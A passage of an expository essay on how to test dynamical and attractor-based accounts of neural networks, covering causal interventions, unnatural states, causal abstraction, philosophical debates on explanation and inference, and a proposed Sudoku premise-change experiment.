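2. It predicts new states better than a null model, which lacks the proposed structure.
3. Changing the variable it describes changes later states and answers in the way it predicts.
4. The attractors decode to correct answers on new problems.
5. The transitions depend on the premises as they would in a valid inference.

This order is for convenience and isn't an established scale. A later claim doesn't depend on all the earlier ones; for example, a network with no attractors could still draw valid conclusions.

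### What each claim needs

A flexible enough curve can fit any set of recordings. Testing whether it also predicts requires runs that were not used in the fitting, and a null model that keeps the ordinary features of the data, such as the length and format of the text.

A variable can predict what a network does without affecting it. Add to the one-unit tanh network a second number y, computed from x by the same formula:

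y(t+1) = tanh(2x(t))

After the first step, y always equals x, so y predicts the network's final state perfectly. But changing y from 0.957 to −0.957 has no effect, because the next step overwrites it with a value computed from x. To show that a variable controls the network's behavior, an experimenter has to predict the network's response to a change in that variable, make the change, and compare the result with that of an equally large change in another direction. Park and Rusch did most of this when they calculated the effect of removing an oscillation before they removed it.

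An experimenter can push the tanh network from one attractor to the other at will, whether or not either attractor corresponds to an answer, so this control isn't evidence that the network answers questions correctly. Testing correctness requires new problems with known answers. Convergence alone isn't enough, because a solver can also settle on a wrong answer.

A network can answer new problems correctly without inferring the answers from the premises. Suppose that it judges whether arguments are valid, and that every invalid argument in the collection contains the word "not" while no valid one does. The network could reach the right attractor on new problems by detecting that word. It would correctly accept "All poodles are dogs, all dogs are mammals, so all poodles are mammals". But it would still accept the argument if the second premise were reversed to "all mammals are dogs", although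 the conclusion would no longer follow. Exposing this shortcut requires changing the premises in ways chosen for their effect on whether the conclusion follows.

### States that the network never visits

An intervention is informative about ordinary runs only if the network handles the changed state as it would a natural one. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three common ways of changing a state and found that all three moved states away from the natural distribution.

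Part of the reason is geometric. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, so it lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that combining coordinates from different points in a region can give a point outside it, unless the region is a box whose sides line up with the axes.

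They also give a small network in which such a state produces the expected answer for the wrong reason. Three units read a state of four numbers and compute

- 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5
- x₂ − 0.5
- x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄

Each unit outputs its result if that result is positive and 0 otherwise, and the network answers A if the outputs add up to more than 0. The natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the natural B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The last unit outputs 0 for all four states.

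A researcher who wants to turn B into A might add the difference between the average A state and the average B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Applied to the first B state, this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network answers A. But the first two units are inactive, and the answer comes entirely from the last unit, which no natural state activates. Even the average of the two A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), scores exactly 0, so the network doesn't classify it as A. This matters for manifolds because many experiments insert average states or points on a curve drawn through averages.

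Grant and colleagues don't reject every experiment that creates an unnatural state. A displacement that has no effect on later layers is harmless for most purposes, and whether a displacement does harm depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. A basin of attraction, for example, includes states that ordinary runs never visit, so Ren and Liu had to start HRM from artificial states to find the boundary between two attractors. Their result correctly describes the update map but doesn't show that ordinary runs come near the boundary.

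An intervention can produce the intended output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, and measuring how far the changed state lies from natural ones may not detect this. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested such measures by planting extra pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. No test prompt activated these pathways, and Liu and Chen could switch them off, so they knew which of about 1.4 million interventions depended on them. In one task, the model had to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Two standard distance measures were worse than chance at picking out the successful interventions that had worked through a planted pathway (AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46), because these tended to produce states closer to the natural ones than genuine interventions did.

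Liu and Chen's own test forces units further along in the network back into the range they have in natural runs and measures how much of the answer's lead disappears. Its AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway made individual units unusually active. In the three larger models, it fell to 0.39 to 0.70 when every unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

It is less clear how often this happens in unaltered models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on unusually active units. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one subject–verb agreement search that Liu and Chen had deliberately kept away from the most obvious directions. In all of these models, the check could have missed unusual combinations of normal activities.

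### Matching any network to any algorithm

To intervene on an abstract variable, such as "the left pair is equal", a researcher also needs a rule for finding that variable in the network's state. The usual framework is *causal abstraction*, in which the researcher takes the variable's value from a run on one input and inserts it into a run on another, in both the algorithm and the network. If the algorithm and the network always give the same answer after such swaps, the network implements the algorithm.

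Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this standard cannot distinguish between algorithms if the rule for finding the variable can be any one-to-one mapping. Under five assumptions, every network that performs a task then meets the standard for every algorithm for that task.

A toy network shows how this can happen. It receives a whole number from 1 to 4, uses the number as its state, and answers yes if the state is above 2.5. Someone claims that it follows a different algorithm: note whether the number is odd, note whether it is 1 or 4, and answer yes if exactly one of these is true. The algorithm is absurd but gives the right answer for all four numbers. If one changes the stored parity and nothing else, its answer always reverses. The following mapping makes the network behave in the same way:

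| Parity and number | Network state | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| odd, 1 | 1 | no |
| even, 2 | 2 | no |
| odd, 3 | 3 | yes |
| even, 4 | 4 | yes |
| even, 1 | 5 | yes |
| odd, 2 | 6 | yes |
| even, 3 | 0 | no |
| odd, 4 | −1 | no |

To change the parity for input 1, the researcher looks up state 1, finds "odd, 1", changes it to "even, 1" and sets the network to state 5. The network outputs yes, as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap works too, even though the network never computes parity. This is possible because no real input produces the last four combinations, so the mapping can send each of them to any unused state that gives the required answer.

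The theorem's assumptions make this trick possible. Different inputs must produce different states in every layer, so a state identifies its input. Every layer must have states that lead to each possible answer. The network must perform the task correctly and have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as the set of all texts is. Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are realistic, and show that transformers with random weights almost always keep inputs distinct if the arithmetic is exact. An attractor works against the first condition because it draws different states together, and rounding can then make them identical.

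Sutter and colleagues trained flexible mappings on networks that could not do their tasks at all. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. In language models with random weights, the swaps produced the algorithm's answer 100% of the time. These models had learned nothing, so the success must have come largely from the mapping.

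A common response is to allow only linear mappings, which are much less flexible. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that these can also mislead, in a study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B. In 27 + 64 = 91, the ones digits add up to 11, so the usual method carries a one. In 18 + 11 = 29, it carries nothing. If the model stores the carry, replacing its value in the first problem with its value from the second should change the answer from 91 to 81.

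They found a linear mapping for which such swaps worked well, but it combined two directions with no evident connection in the model. One direction separated problems with a carry from those without, and the other pushed the answer up or down by ten. Under the mapping, a difference along the first produced a push along the second. When the researchers removed both directions from the state, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of the model may have compensated, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model normally carries the one in this way.

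Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, respond to the theorem differently. They accept that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the mapping does give control over its answers. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network does with new inputs, and that not every implementation provides one. The toy mapping fails this test. If the network receives the number 5, its state is 5, which the mapping translates as "even, 1". Sutter and colleagues' mappings failed in a similar way when the test sentences contained names absent from training.

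This response seems better because it sets a test instead of choosing a class of mappings in advance. It also explains why claims about a puzzle solver's final attractors are better supported than claims about its intermediate results. The solver's own output layer decodes the final state, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a mapping. If she claims that the state also stores a list of possible digits for each cell, she has to choose a probe or mapping to find that list, and the same problem arises.

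### Do dynamical descriptions explain?

Philosophers disagree about whether a description of attractors or curves explains anything, even if it passes these checks. Their debate was originally about minds and brains.

In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), Tim van Gelder compared two ways to keep a steam engine at a constant speed. A computer could measure the speed, compare it with the target, calculate a correction and adjust the valve. James Watt's governor controls the speed without these separate steps. Two weighted arms spin with the engine and rise as it speeds up, which closes the valve and slows the engine down. The arm angle and the engine speed continuously affect each other, and a pair of coupled equations describes the whole process. Van Gelder suggested that cognition might be more like the governor than the computer.

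A later stage of the debate concerned a model of finger movements by Haken, Kelso and Bunz. If φ is the difference in phase between two wagging fingers, the model is

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

where a and b are positive. Moving the fingers together (φ = 0) is always stable. Moving them alternately (φ = 180°) is stable only if b is greater than a/4. The ratio b/a falls as people move faster, so alternating fingers should suddenly start to move together, and they do.

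Chemero and Silberstein argued in *After the Philosophy of Mind* (2008) that a model of this kind explains behaviour if it accurately describes that behaviour and predicts what would have happened in other circumstances. Kaplan and Craver disagreed in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). They argued that a model explains only if at least some of its variables correspond to parts or activities of the system, and the relations between those variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. By this standard, the finger equation describes what happens very precisely but doesn't explain it, because it leaves out what in the nervous system produces the switch.

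Ross replied in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (2015) that some explanations work by leaving the parts out. As their input increases, many neurons with different molecular machinery begin to fire in the same way, starting at very low rates. Mathematicians can reduce detailed models of all these neurons to one simple equation. A list of one neuron's parts would not explain why they share this behaviour, but the reduction does, because it shows that their molecular differences don't affect it.

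Kim's looped networks are a close parallel. The simple neuron equation can be written as

dv/dt = v² + I

where I is the input above the firing threshold. This has the same form as Kim's equation for the slow passage after a fold, and the time between firings is likewise proportional to I^(−1/2). Networks with different weights obeyed Kim's law because they all had a fold, so the fold explains their common timing in Ross's sense. But it would explain the timing equally well if the network's decision were wrong.

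Kaplan and Craver's demand is easier to meet for artificial networks than for brains, since researchers know every weight and can record every unit. A fixed point of the network's actual update map meets it because the point is itself a state of the network. A curve drawn through averaged states meets it only if later layers use the curve, as Gurnee and colleagues showed they do for a curve representing character counts. Even if good prediction can be explanatory, their account explains more than a plot of the same curve would.

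### One process at two levels

A dynamical description doesn't have to compete with an algorithm. An ancient method for finding the square root of a number a repeats the step

x(t+1) = ½(x(t) + a/x(t))

One algorithm for finding √a repeatedly averages the current guess with a divided by that guess. For a = 2, starting from 1, it gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142. The algorithm is also a dynamical system with an attractor at √a, whose basin is the positive numbers. The averaging rule explains why the attractor is at √a, and the dynamics explain why even a bad first guess converges to it, as long as the guess is positive.

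The attractor doesn't determine the algorithm, though. The rule

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1(2 − x(t)²)

also settles at √2 from a start of 1, but it goes through 1.1, 1.179 and 1.240 on the way and uses no division. To decide between two algorithms, a researcher has to look at the intermediate states or at what happens when the input changes. Descriptions at different levels conflict only if they predict different things. A procedure that solves Sudoku purely by elimination, for example, never restores a digit it has ruled out, so a solver whose state repeatedly lost and recovered the same candidate would not be following it.

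Van Gelder thought the angle of the governor's arms does not represent the engine's speed, because the two are too closely coupled. Geiger and colleagues use three criteria for representation: a state must carry information about something, the system must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent that thing. The arm angle arguably meets all three. It rises with the speed, it controls the valve, and a sticking hinge would make it indicate the wrong speed. So a system can be a good example of continuous dynamics and still have a state that represents something.

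### What an inference requires

Whether any of this amounts to inference depends on what an inference is. *What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) is about a person who reasons from some beliefs to others. In its example, someone wakes up, recalls that it rained last night, knows that rain makes the streets wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. This takes little effort, but the person does it consciously. Boghossian sets aside automatic, unconscious processes.

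He also proposes a *Taking Condition*, which requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion for that reason. This separates inference from mere causation. If someone believes that it rained, and a blow to the head causes her to believe that the streets are wet, she has not inferred that they are wet.

The taking condition may lead to a regress. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is another belief, then moving from the premises and this belief to the conclusion looks like another inference, which needs another taking. Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that processes below the level of the person can't satisfy the condition, but concludes that philosophers should drop it. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't account for all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference. Boghossian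 has continued to defend the view that inference is something a thinker does, most directly in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018).

Without the condition, something else has to distinguish inference from mere causation. One candidate is sensitivity to the premises. The thinker reaches the conclusion because of their content, and would reach a different one, or none, if they supported something different. The victim of the blow fails this test, because she would have formed the same belief whatever she remembered about the weather. But a pocket calculator passes it for arithmetic, so anyone who denies that calculators infer needs a further requirement.

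*Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) sets a different requirement, that a good account of inference should explain why there is something paradoxical about saying "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain gives no reason to think so". A theory based on sensitivity alone needs more to explain this, since a calculator makes no judgment about whether its inputs support its output.

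Sensitivity is the requirement that experiments on a neural network can address. A researcher could also look for a state that encodes "these clues rule out a 3 here" and check whether changing only that state prevents the network from reaching the conclusion. Boghossian would probably not count this as taking, because it is a process inside the system and not an act by a thinker. The shape of a network's trajectories cannot settle whether it is a thinker. Claiming that its transitions depend on the premises as a valid inference would is therefore weaker than claiming that it infers in Boghossian's sense, but it is still a demanding claim.

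### Changing one given digit

Sudoku works well for testing this kind of sensitivity because the given digits are the premises and the rules determine what follows from them. The experimenter changes one given digit and checks whether the answer changes where the rules require it. This change often produces a puzzle with no solution or several, so the test needs pairs of puzzles that differ in one given digit and have exactly one solution each.

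A 4 × 4 grid is small enough to check by hand. Every row, column and 2 × 2 box must contain the digits 1 to 4. In this pair, only the top left digit differs:

| | Puzzle A | Solution A | Puzzle B | Solution B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 · · 4 | 1 2 3 4 | 3 · · 4 | 3 2 1 4 |
| Row 2 | · · · 2 | 3 4 1 2 | · · · 2 | 1 4 3 2 |
| Row 3 | 2 · · · | 2 1 4 3 | 2 · · · | 2 1 4 3 |
| Row 4 | · 3 · · | 4 3 2 1 | · 3 · · | 4 3 2 1 |

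Changing the 1 to a 3 forces three other cells to change and leaves the other twelve unchanged. The third cell of row 2 is the most informative. It shares no row, column or box with the changed digit, so the change can reach it only through another cell. A solver that adjusted only the cells in the digit's own row, column and box would get it wrong. The top right box already contains 4 and 2, so its two empty cells must hold 1 and 3. In puzzle A, row 1 already has a 1, so the 3 goes in row 1 and the 1 in row 2. In puzzle B, the 1 and 3 swap places.

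The next step is to predict the solver's behaviour from its dynamics. A solver that reads the puzzle at every step has the update map F(z, p), where z is the state and p is the encoded puzzle. Changing a given digit changes the map, so attractors can move, appear or disappear. The tanh network with an added input c illustrates this:

x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t) + c)

Suppose the network's task is to report the sign of c. If it starts at 0, it always gets this right. With c = 0.3, it settles at a positive value. If c then changes to −0.3 while the network is running, a positive attractor remains at about 0.908, so the state stays positive and the answer is wrong. The positive attractor disappears only when c falls below −0.533, where the slope of the map at that fixed point reaches 1. Anyone can calculate this threshold without running the network.

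The same calculation is possible in a larger solver, at least in one that reliably settles:

1. Run the solver on puzzle A until it reaches a fixed point that decodes to solution A.
2. Change p in small steps from the encoding of A to that of B, recalculating the fixed point and its eigenvalues each time. The mixed encodings are unnatural inputs, but they serve only to calculate a prediction for B, which is an ordinary puzzle.
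3. If the fixed point disappears or becomes unstable on the way, predict that the state will leave when the digit changes. The direction in which stability is lost, passed through the output layer, predicts which cells will change first. If a stable fixed point survives and still decodes to solution A, predict that the solver will keep its old answer.
4. Return to the settled state for A, replace the digit in a single step and let the solver run.
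5. Run puzzle B from many fresh starting states as well.

Fresh runs show whether the answer depends on the changed premise. Replacing the premise mid-run shows whether the solver can still respond after it has settled, and whether the account of its basins is right. The tanh network passes with fresh runs but fails mid-run if the change is small. A person who refuses to revise a conclusion fails in the same way, although she may have inferred it properly. FPRM would be a better subject than TRM because TRM's solved states have strongly expanding directions, which could make a local calculation unreliable.

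Correct answers to both puzzles would not show how the solver reached them, so the experimenter should also remove clues. In puzzle A, the 3 in row 1 has two independent justifications. One uses the 2 in row 2, as above. The other uses the 3 in row 4, which rules out a 3 in the second column of row 1, so the 3 must go in the third cell. That cell must still be 3 if the experimenter deletes only one of these clues, but it could be 2 or 3 if she deletes both. A solver that tracks what follows from the clues should therefore stay certain after either deletion alone and become uncertain after both. Solvers trained only on puzzles with one solution may behave oddly when there are several, so a failure here would be harder to interpret than a failure on the original pair.

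Contradictory clues are another control. Changing the top left digit to a 4 puts two 4s in row 1, so the puzzle has no solution. If a solver still settled quickly on a complete grid and signaled that it had finished, that would show that its confidence doesn't depend on whether a valid solution exists.

A real experiment should use many pairs of 9 × 9 puzzles, with a conventional program to check that each has one solution. There are only 288 complete 4 × 4 grids, so a network could store them all and pass the test on the original pair by looking up the grid that matches the clues, without working through any chain of cells. There are about 6.7 × 10²¹ complete 9 × 9 grids, far too many to store.
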